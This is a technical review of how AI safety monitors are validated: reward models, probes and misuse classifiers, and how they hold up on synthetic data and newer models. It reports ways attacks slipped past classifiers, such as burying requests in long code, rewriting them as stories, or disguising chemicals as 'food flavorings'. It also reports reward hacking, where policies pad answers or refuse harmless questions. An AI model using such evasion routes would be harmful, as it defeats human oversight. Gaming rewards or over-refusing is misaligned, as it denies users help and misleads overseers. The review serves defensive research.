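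If a tool flags none of 300 harmless items, we can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless items with no flags.

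Small sets also limit which thresholds a developer can choose. One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets for deception has 27 honest examples. A single false alarm on that set gives a false alarm rate of 3.7%, so a developer can't use it to find the threshold that gives a 1% rate.

How often a tool catches harmful cases is at least as hard to measure. If it catches 27 of 30 natural positives, the observed rate is 90%, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from roughly 74% to 97%. If it catches 24 of 30 after the model is updated, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%, which mostly overlaps the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 80%, the developer would need about 200 positives from each version of the model.

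These intervals also assume that the items are a random sample of the inputs the tool will receive. If the tool flags none of 30,000 harmless requests from last year, that result tightly bounds only last year's false-positive rate.

### Validation data that a model writes

Developers can make up for the shortage of positive examples by having a model write them. Checkervarty notes that probe training data is almost always synthetic, because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that people most want to monitor. The same shortage affects validation data.

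Generated tests can find failures that human-written ones miss. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) built test questions on self-harm and medical advice from a detailed tree of topics. They searched for published sources on each topic and had a model write questions tied to particular harms, places and groups of people. One misuse classifier passed 13.69% of human-written self-harm questions as safe, but 56.35% of the generated ones. Some of those passes may have been correct. The reviewers checked that the questions were on topic, but an on-topic question can be harmless, such as a researcher's question about self-harm.

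The detail in the prompts affected how hard the synthetic questions were. When Rashid and colleagues simply asked a model for test questions, the results were mostly easier than the human-written ones, with fewer failures in seven of eight comparisons across four chat models and two topics.

The main risk is that the tool learns to recognise the generator. Suppose a developer has a model write all the harmful prompts for a classifier and takes the harmless ones from real users. The classifier could separate the two by style alone. If the test set comes from the same sources, the AUROC could be close to 1 even though the classifier would miss harmful requests that people write. It would also flag harmless text written by other models, which is common in a coding assistant's traffic. Probes could easily rely on style in the same way, because a direction in models' activations separates machine-written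 from human text. Having the same model write both classes removes this shortcut, but the model may still write harmful prompts in a recognisable way.

Checkervarty's results fit this concern. For all three concepts, probes transferred better between kinds of generated conversation than between kinds of real conversation. For instruction following, the scores were 0.80 and 0.59, so a purely synthetic test would have made that probe look much more general than it was. The experiment doesn't show whether the generators' style caused the difference.

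Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a related bias in machine translation. They told three models to write texts that varied in topic, length and style, then ranked all three models' translations of them. A model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on texts it had written than on the other models' texts. When it also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Each model's texts resembled one another even across topics, and choosing more varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. The study used languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, and Xu and colleagues consider these patterns minimal in widely used languages. A set of English safety prompts might therefore be less biased.

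A human-written benchmark isn't always a reliable standard for measuring this bias. *Silencer* (2025), another study of models that write their own tests, found that some models seemed to do worse on their own tests than on human-written ones. It traced this to contamination, which had inflated those models' scores on the human-written tests.

Using different generators for training and testing is the simplest precaution that can make generated sets more trustworthy. Varying the style also helps. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), style instructions accounted for most of the improvement in a classifier that identifies what speakers in a dialogue want, apparently because they kept the classifier from learning shortcuts.

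In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) use synthetic data for a model that sorts legal documents. They split the phrases and templates used to generate the documents into four sets, for training, validation, threshold selection and testing, with no paraphrases shared between them. They also train a simple classifier on surface features such as length. If it predicts the labels better than it does when the labels are shuffled at random, a model could learn to rely on those features instead of the content, so they rewrite the material. An oversight team could run the same check on generated attacks.

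Comparing generated items with real ones is the most direct check, but small samples again limit what it can show. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect made-up citations, compared real and synthetic examples of nine types of error on title length, number of authors and year. Six types showed no significant difference. The researchers decline to call the two sources equivalent, because with only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, the tests could have missed a difference.

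Synthetic validation data also can't support the strongest statistical guarantees. Some methods for setting thresholds guarantee a maximum error rate, but only if the calibration data and the live data are exchangeable, meaning roughly that both are random draws from the same source. Antunes and colleagues point out that synthetic data can't meet this condition, so they use it to choose working thresholds and reserve the methods with guarantees for deployment, where real calibration data exists.

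## Do reward models still rank answers correctly for models trained on synthetic data?

No experiment varies the share of synthetic training data directly. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which one reward model scores answers from different sources, or several reward models train the same policy. These experiments use ordinary open models as policies, and those models differ in many ways at once.

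### Accuracy on whose answers?

Razin and colleagues caution that a reward model's accuracy depends on the answer pairs in the test, so a figure such as "76% accurate" is incomplete without a description of those pairs.

Their experiment shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. They trained a reward model on answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on new prompts. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human judges to define the true preference. The new reward model ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. When both answers came from Pythia-2.8B, the small open model it was meant to help train, it ranked 58.7% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

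Unfamiliar answers account for only part of that 17.5-point gap. The pairs are also harder to rank, because two answers from the same small model are often close in quality. Even a reward model that Razin and colleagues trained entirely on pairs from Pythia ranked only 66.0% of Pythia's pairs correctly. That suggests about 7 points of the gap are due to the training data and about 10 to harder pairs. With about 110 labelled pairs from each source, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a 17.5-point gap.

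### Shift before training and shift during training

A policy's answers can differ from the reward model's data for two reasons. The policy may write differently from the start because it learned from different text, and reinforcement learning then pushes it towards whatever scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" between the training data and the optimised policy's answers, which covers both. Measuring the policy before reinforcement learning separates them:

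total gap = (accuracy on validation answers − accuracy on the starting policy's answers) + (accuracy on the starting policy's answers − accuracy on the optimised policy's answers).

The 17.5 points are all in the first bracket, because Razin and colleagues sampled Pythia's answers before any reinforcement learning. Reward hacking happens in the second bracket. If longer answers tended to win in the preference data, for example, a policy can learn to pad its answers and score well while becoming less useful. This can happen even to a policy trained only on human text. Synthetic training data mainly affects the first bracket, so the rest of this section focuses on that bracket.

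Theorists have often assumed that the first bracket is zero. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the classical assumption that the reward model and the policy share the same initial distribution of answers. This assumption is reasonable if the developer collects preferences on the policy's own answers, but much less so if the reward model dates from an earlier generation of models.

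### Two earlier studies

An early study of the problem, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), translated the test data of a reward model that judged English summaries. The model's accuracy was 72.3% on the original English. It fell to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated into French, Spanish or German, but to 65.7% when only the summaries were translated.

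They also measured calibration error. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size. Translating the summaries raised the error from 14.5% to 20.0%, while translating the prompts lowered it to 10.8%.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. With a few changes to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. A newer model's fluent answers are probably more like the lightly altered text, which is worrying because that is where the reward model was overconfident. But this is an extrapolation, and LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes do not represent any real-world shift.

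Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's validation accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. They trained ten reward models on copies of the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped in each copy. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true preference, which gave 90 combinations of "true" and imperfect reward models. For each combination, they compared a policy optimised for the imperfect model with one optimised for the "true" model.

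The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. It was 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh for these numbers. However, reward models of similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality.

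One of their results complicates the case for on-policy testing. When they measured accuracy on answers from the policy itself, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.65, but fell to 0.64 for best-of-n. This may be because all ten reward models started from the same language model and differed only in random label noise, which should do similar damage whoever wrote the answers. The experiment could not reveal the more systematic weakness that a reward model fitted to another model's style would have.

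The quality of the test answers mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the better answer in each pair ranked near the top and the worse one ranked in the middle. A benchmark full of plainly bad answers may therefore be a poor guide to training a policy that seldom writes them.

### A correct ranking can still train a policy slowly

Even a reward model with perfect accuracy trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores with the reward variance, which for a given prompt is

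variance = ½ × the average of (r(A) − r(B))², where A and B are two answers sampled independently from the policy.

Suppose a policy gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the reward variance is 0.16. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the variance is 0.0001. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance across prompts, raised to the power of −1/3. The 1,600-fold drop in variance in this example would raise that minimum about twelvefold, other things being equal.

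They tested the theorem with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. Pythia improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models that spread the scores further apart. Across the reward models, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to illustrate the theorem. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving the policy and can make it worse.

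The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, different reward models worked best for different policies. Synthetic data could plausibly cause problems without affecting the ranking. If it makes a policy's answers to the same prompt more alike, their rewards will tend to be closer together and training will slow down.

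### Matched and mismatched reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety. In most areas, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the answers come from 20 models and, in some cases, from people.

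The benchmark is a good predictor of how reward models perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on seven tasks was 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table leaves out three reward models that they deliberately spoiled with flipped labels.

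| Reward models | Benchmark score | Tulu after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built on another base model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Among the matched reward models, a difference of nearly 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the trained policy. The lowest-scoring matched model, at 49.8, raised Tulu's score by 6.1 points. The highest scorer in the whole experiment, at 72.6, was built on another base model and raised Tulu's score by only 0.4. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. The worst of the spoiled ones scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

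The three reward models in the bottom row were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. This is a smaller difference than "another base model" suggests, because Tulu and Llama Instruct were both built from the same pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B Base, and differ only in their post-training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

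The last column of the table shows that the three mismatched reward models were the best of the 14 at picking good answers from Tulu's samples. They apparently ranked the starting policy's answers well, and the problem arose during PPO. They may have given typical Tulu answers scores that were too close together, or they may have wrongly scored the new answers that Tulu moved towards. The experiment doesn't show which. It is therefore only weak evidence that a mismatch makes reward models worse at ranking answers, though it is strong evidence that good ranking is not enough for training.

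The two reward models in the middle row were trained only on Skywork, a different collection of preference data. The matched models' training data included Tulu's own preference data, which contains answers sampled from the Tulu model. The middle-row models had therefore not been trained on similar prompts or similar answers, and they also scored below most of the matched models at best-of-16.

Suppose a developer keeps last year's reward model and post-trains a new policy on reasoning traces from a stronger model. Even if both started from the same pre-trained model, their post-training would differ, much as it does between Llama Instruct and Tulu. Based on three runs at one model size, that difference could eliminate most of the benefit of training. Different pre-training data would be a further mismatch, which Malik and colleagues did not test because they used only reward models that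 share Tulu's tokenizer. They recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within one's own training pipeline rather than simply downloading the finished model.

They also found that reward models slightly favour the writing of their own base model. On 977 prompts with answers from eight models, reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. A bonus that applied equally to everything a policy writes would not affect training, because training depends only on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. It could still distort a comparison between two policies, or the filtering of synthetic data from several generators. A policy trained on Llama's text might well inherit some of the bonus that Llama-based reward models give to Llama's answers, but they did not test this.

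### Rewards for refusing harmless questions

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained Llama 2 policies to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, policies trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second harmlessness reward model, not used in training, penalised them.

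The problem affected every training method compared. It did not appear on another dataset, BeaverTails, because the prompts there are genuinely harmful and refusing is the right response. A developer who validated the reward model only on harmful prompts would have missed the problem.

These policies had already been through reinforcement learning, so the case does not isolate the shift that exists before it. Reinforcement learning made the refusals common by exploiting an error already in the reward model. A policy that refuses often from the start would encounter that error sooner. The SYNTH model's frequent refusals on unfamiliar subjects suggest that synthetic data can create this habit, but nobody seems to have tested an older harmlessness reward model on such a policy.

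Two reward models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends evaluating a trained policy with independent tests as well as with the reward model used to train it.

### A reward that held up on a new policy

Reward models don't always fail on an unfamiliar policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a judge model's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. The researchers compared the rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 answers from each training run. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

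Neither judge was calibrated on this policy's answers, and those answers kept changing during training. The result therefore covers both kinds of shift at once, and is the best evidence here that a reward can stay reliable. But the questions had an answer key, and correctness doesn't depend on phrasing, whereas a preference between two essays often does. Only part of the improvement in the reward carried over to the policy, because both judges gave almost no usable signal for some groups of answers.

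### Fresh labels on current answers

The most direct fix is to sample answers from the new policy, label them and retrain the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, varying how many of the training prompts came with pairs of Pythia's own answers. The other prompts kept their original UltraFeedback pairs.

| Pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
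|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Replacing half the pairs with fresh ones gained 5.3 of the 7.3 points available on the policy's answers and lost almost nothing on the old ones. Raising the share replaced from 75% to 100% gained another 0.4 points on the policy's answers but lost 10.2 on UltraFeedback. A developer who wants the reward model to work for more than one policy therefore has good reason to keep some of the old data. Fresh pairs also doubled the reward variance, which should speed up training.

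Accuracy of 66% is still not high, and it would probably be lower with real labels. ArmoRM both labelled the fresh pairs and defined the right answer, so the labels contained no errors, whereas human judges disagree with one another, especially about answers of similar quality. Checking that the repair worked also takes more labels than finding the problem did. A developer would need roughly 700 test pairs for each reward model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 58.7% to 66.0%, or probably fewer if both models score the same pairs. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed labelling budget, accuracy predicts policy quality better with more answers per prompt, so it may be worth using fewer prompts and labelling several answers to each.

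### Adapting the reward model to the policy

Malik and colleagues advise building the reward model on the policy's own lineage, and their PPO results give this approach the clearest quantitative support. The developer must train a new reward model for each new family of policies but can reuse the old preference data. The approach also sacrifices some independence, since a reward model that shares the policy's origins may share its blind spots.

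*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes giving the reward model the policy's hidden-state activations as well as the text of its answer, so that the reward model has information about how the policy is changing. The paper proves that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error, provided the combined representation is at least somewhat aligned with the true reward. The actual error may not fall, however. It could stay at 10%, for example, while the bound drops from 20% to 15%. Relying on the policy's activations also creates a risk that a text-only reward model doesn't have, because retraining the policy could change those activations and make a frozen reward model less accurate.

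### Keeping the policy close to familiar answers

A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The ideal result of such training is a policy in which

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β).

Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model wrongly scores the bad one 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main runs, the ideal policy gives the bad answer about 7.4 (e²) times as often as the good one. With β = 0.2, the ratio is about 1.6. A higher β, which means a stronger penalty, reduces the harm from wrong rankings, but the policy still favors the bad answer at any β. It also reduces what the policy gains from correct rankings.

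The penalty keeps the policy near its own starting point, which is not necessarily near the reward model's data. If synthetic training has already given the policy a style unfamiliar to the reward model, the penalty keeps the policy close to that style, because it limits only the shift that optimisation adds. Lee and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.2, and their policies still learned to refuse the yogurt question.

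A developer could instead fine-tune the policy on answers from the reward model's training data before using the reward model. Razin and colleagues tried this with Pythia and UltraFeedback, but reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's own answers still trained it poorly. If the policy has learned a new way of reasoning from synthetic traces, this fine-tuning may also undo what it learned.

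### Pre-training on differences between policies

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, try to make a reward model less dependent on any one source of answers. Their method, POLAR, starts training without human preferences. For each prompt, one model writes two answers and a different model writes a third. The reward model takes one of the first two as a reference and learns to score the other above the third. It uses the usual preference formula, with "written by the same model" in place of "preferred".

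The second stage uses human judgement. People ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to score the second-best answer above the worst, using the best as the reference. In use, the reward model needs a reference answer for every prompt and rewards the policy for answers that resemble the reference in the ways people care about.

The 7-billion-parameter version learned from 3.6 trillion tokens written by 184 models and intermediate checkpoints. Pre-training took about 160,000 GPU-hours (912 GPUs for about 175 hours), while the human-preference stage took about 8 GPU-hours. In a test where reward models had to tell the second-best answer from the third-best, it was 81.0% accurate on science and technical questions and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for earlier reward models. When Dou and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1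 8B, that model's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 when it was trained with the best of the older reward models.

Pre-training on differences between policies accounts for only part of the gain. On another policy, InternLM3-8B, the average rose 6.7 points, from 56.5 to 63.2. A conventional reward model trained on the same human rankings accounted for 3.2 of those points, adding reference answers for 1.0, and pre-training for 2.4. The reward models without pre-training had been competitive on the preference test, so their weakness appeared only when they were used to train a policy.

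It is unclear whether POLAR helps with a new kind of policy. Dou and colleagues trained four policies with it, and three of them, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, were among the models that generated its pre-training data. For the fourth, InternLM3-8B, the data included answers from 78 checkpoints of its base model. The reward model had therefore been pre-trained on text from each policy or a closely related model. A developer could add a new policy's answers to the pre-training data without human labels, and could replace the reference answers without retraining the reward model. But a policy whose training data differs sharply from that of all 184 models in the pre-training pool would be a harder test than any they ran.

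## Do misuse classifiers still work on text from newer models?

An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. Training a model on synthetic data can change how it phrases its answers but doesn't change the requests people send it, so this training affects output classifiers more directly.

Misuse classifiers can flag harmless text because of its phrasing. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety method that led a model to discuss a sensitive topic harmlessly instead of refusing. Llama Guard sometimes flagged the new answers as unsafe. The paper attributes this partly to style, citing Eiras and colleagues (2025), who found that changes of style alone raised Llama Guard's false-positive rate, although human annotators saw no change in harmfulness. The method's developers had a reason to prefer this explanation,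 since the alternative was that they had made the model less safe. However, the human labels in the earlier study lend it some support.

Input classifiers are less exposed to a change of policy, but AI agents now act as users too. An agent that plans a job may write instructions for other agents, and its prompts can include retrieved documents, whole code repositories and the results of earlier commands. The wording and length of these requests depend on the model behind the agent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on an open input classifier, warns that a safe prompt can become unsafe when combined with tool output or retrieved documents, which the classifier does not check. No published test appears to compare the same input classifier's error rates on requests from people and from agents.

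### The same detectors on successive models

Hate-speech detectors, which are misuse classifiers for a single kind of harm, have been tested most directly. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran eight existing detectors on 7,838 hand-labelled texts that six language models wrote about 34 groups of people, and on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The table shows macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

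| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| TweetHate (TweetNLP) | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

Three of these four detectors did much worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. Perspective did worse mostly because it raised more false alarms, with its false-positive rate rising from 18.5% to 53.7%. Its true-positive rate, calculated from the F1 scores and the number of texts of each kind, was about 94% on GPT-3.5's text and 98% on GPT-4's, so it missed a slightly smaller share of the newer model's hateful texts. GPT-4 also produced a smaller share of hateful texts, but that accounts for only about 0.04 of the 0.26 drop in Perspective's F1.

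Shen and colleagues trace the false alarms largely to swearing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, for emphasis or even in praise, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Many of the texts came from jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals and may encourage swearing, so the rates in ordinary use could be much lower.

The result is weak evidence about synthetic data. GPT-4's texts had a more varied vocabulary than GPT-3.5's and were harder for a language model to predict, whereas model-written training text tends to be less varied and easier to predict than human text. Detectors built largely on human posts also did not do best on human posts. Perspective scored 0.679 on them, far below its score on GPT-3.5's texts, perhaps because the human posts were more varied. This comparison is rough because the human posts came from another dataset with its own labels.

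Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) found much the same drop in a replication, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They reran the detectors on the original texts, choosing each threshold to maximise F1. Perspective scored 0.933 on GPT-3.5's text and 0.613 on GPT-4's. TweetHate, which had held up in the original study, fell from 0.909 to 0.746, so its apparent robustness depended on the test setup. OpenAI's newer moderation classifier scored 0.658 on GPT-4's text, no better than the older one's 0.673.

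Becker and colleagues also tried to extend the test to newer models, but three of the models they prompted, GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano, produced no hateful text. GPT-5-nano declined 83% of the requests. The researchers conclude that detectors still do significantly worse on models such as GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5, but without hateful examples from the newer models, this finding can only describe false alarms. A new jailbreak for GPT-5-nano might well produce hateful text that the detectors miss, and this experiment could not test for that. Better refusals make it harder to measure a classifier's true-positive rate on the models it has to cover.

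Other tests are more encouraging. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained small classifiers to judge whether a model's answer was harmful, then tested them on 42,899 examples from four frontier models on two benchmarks. The training data included neither benchmark, and some of the models came out after it was assembled. The two classifiers with reported AUROCs reached 0.939 and 0.929, so they could still rank answers from newer models. However, AUROC doesn't show whether an old threshold would give the same error rates. The reference labels came from automated judges, so any mistakes the judges shared with the classifiers would not count as errors.

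*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of harmfulness judges varied widely with the model that wrote the answer and the attack used to produce it. For some combinations of model and attack, the judges did little better than guessing. But answers from the larger Qwen-3-32B tended to be easier to judge than those from Llama-3.1-8B, so answers from more capable models aren't always harder to classify.

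All of these tests compare ordinary models that differ in many ways at once, and none varies the share of synthetic data the models were trained on. They show that a fixed classifier's error rates can rise or fall greatly from one model to the next.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

In the best-documented deployed case, Kramár and colleagues built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for cyber attacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google later put into production. They changed the prompts but kept the monitored model fixed, so the study measures the effect of different requests, not of a new model.

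The probes were trained on ordinary short prompts, short attacks, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and conversations of several turns. Their thresholds were chosen using only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, with the ordinary prompts taken from a different Google product than the training traffic. Because real attacks are rare, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack in this choice. The test set covered all the training categories and four new ones: long harmless prompts, long attacks, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a model had rewritten as stories.

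The long harmless prompts were mostly code from software repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the team put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. A coding agent could easily produce prompts with this structure.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
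| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 parts | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages a score over every token. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 6 and each of 900,000 tokens of code scores −2. Adding the request to the code raises the average by less than 0.001, so no useful threshold can separate the code with the request from the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but 900,000 tokens with small weights can still outweigh 50 with large ones.

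The team's MultiMax design uses the highest token score instead of an average. Surrounding code therefore doesn't lower the score of a harmful request, but a single harmless token that scores high by accident can cause a false alarm. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and about 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

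The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a single stray token usually has less effect. It recovered nearly all the accuracy on long attacks without training on long examples. Training the older attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

Besides changes in length, the study tested attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of these, compared with 8.6% of the original short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. This is the closest the study comes to testing model-written requests, but the rewriting was meant to hide the attacks, so the gap is weak evidence about model-written requests in general.

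Passing uncertain cases to a language model reduced both error and cost. Used alone, the rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash brought the error below both figures. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

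### Generating the training data from written rules

Constitutional classifiers are trained on examples that a language model writes from a constitution, the developer's list of rules about what to block and what to allow. If the threats or the policy change, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting for people to write and label them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on buying restricted chemicals. A model trained without the usual refusals wrote requests for each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team also translated and paraphrased the examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, generated new attacks and added harmless text collected from contractors. It then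 trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, which could stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make a model guarded by classifiers answer ten forbidden questions. Those who took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none found a single method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. That prototype refused too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

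New training data can't fix every weakness in a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across several functions in a program, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier checked only the answer, which looked harmless without the request. Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together and is trained the same way as the old input classifier. Serious vulnerabilities fell from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Because an exchange classifier checks text from both users and the model, a change in either can affect it.

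The threshold still came from fixed human-era data. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In production, the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, so the refusal rate on WildChat was up to 2.6 times the rate in production. The classifier may not have become worse, since WildChat may contain more suspicious requests than Anthropic's traffic. But a developer willing to refuse 0.1% of requests would have refused fewer than intended, and perhaps missed more attacks as a result.

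The version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a probe to check every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two tools' scores. In a December 2025 trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It cost 3.5% as much to run as the older pair of classifiers, and 1,736 hours of attacks turned up one serious vulnerability. Across these versions, the guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5 without any loss of robustness. But Anthropic also rebuilt the classifiers, so this is evidence for updating them and doesn't show that frozen classifiers would stay reliable. The probe also reads the guarded model's activations, so each new model can shift the probe's scores.

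A more recent update changed the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The update shows how quickly a developer can regenerate a classifier's data. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much the change weakened protection, if at all.

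### What a classifier can learn from synthetic text

Training a classifier on examples written from a constitution makes it depend on the model that writes them rather than on old human examples. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier's behavior shows that it was trained on model-written text. They trained hundreds of small classifiers for film-review sentiment, news topics and spam, using only human text, only model-written text, or a mixture. Then they gave each classifier 200 model-written texts and measured its average confidence in the correct label.

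Classifiers trained on synthetic text were more confident on synthetic text. That difference alone let the researchers identify the kind of classifier with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The method worked about equally well for any share of synthetic text in the training data from 10% to 100%. But both kinds of classifier had similar accuracy on human-written test data.

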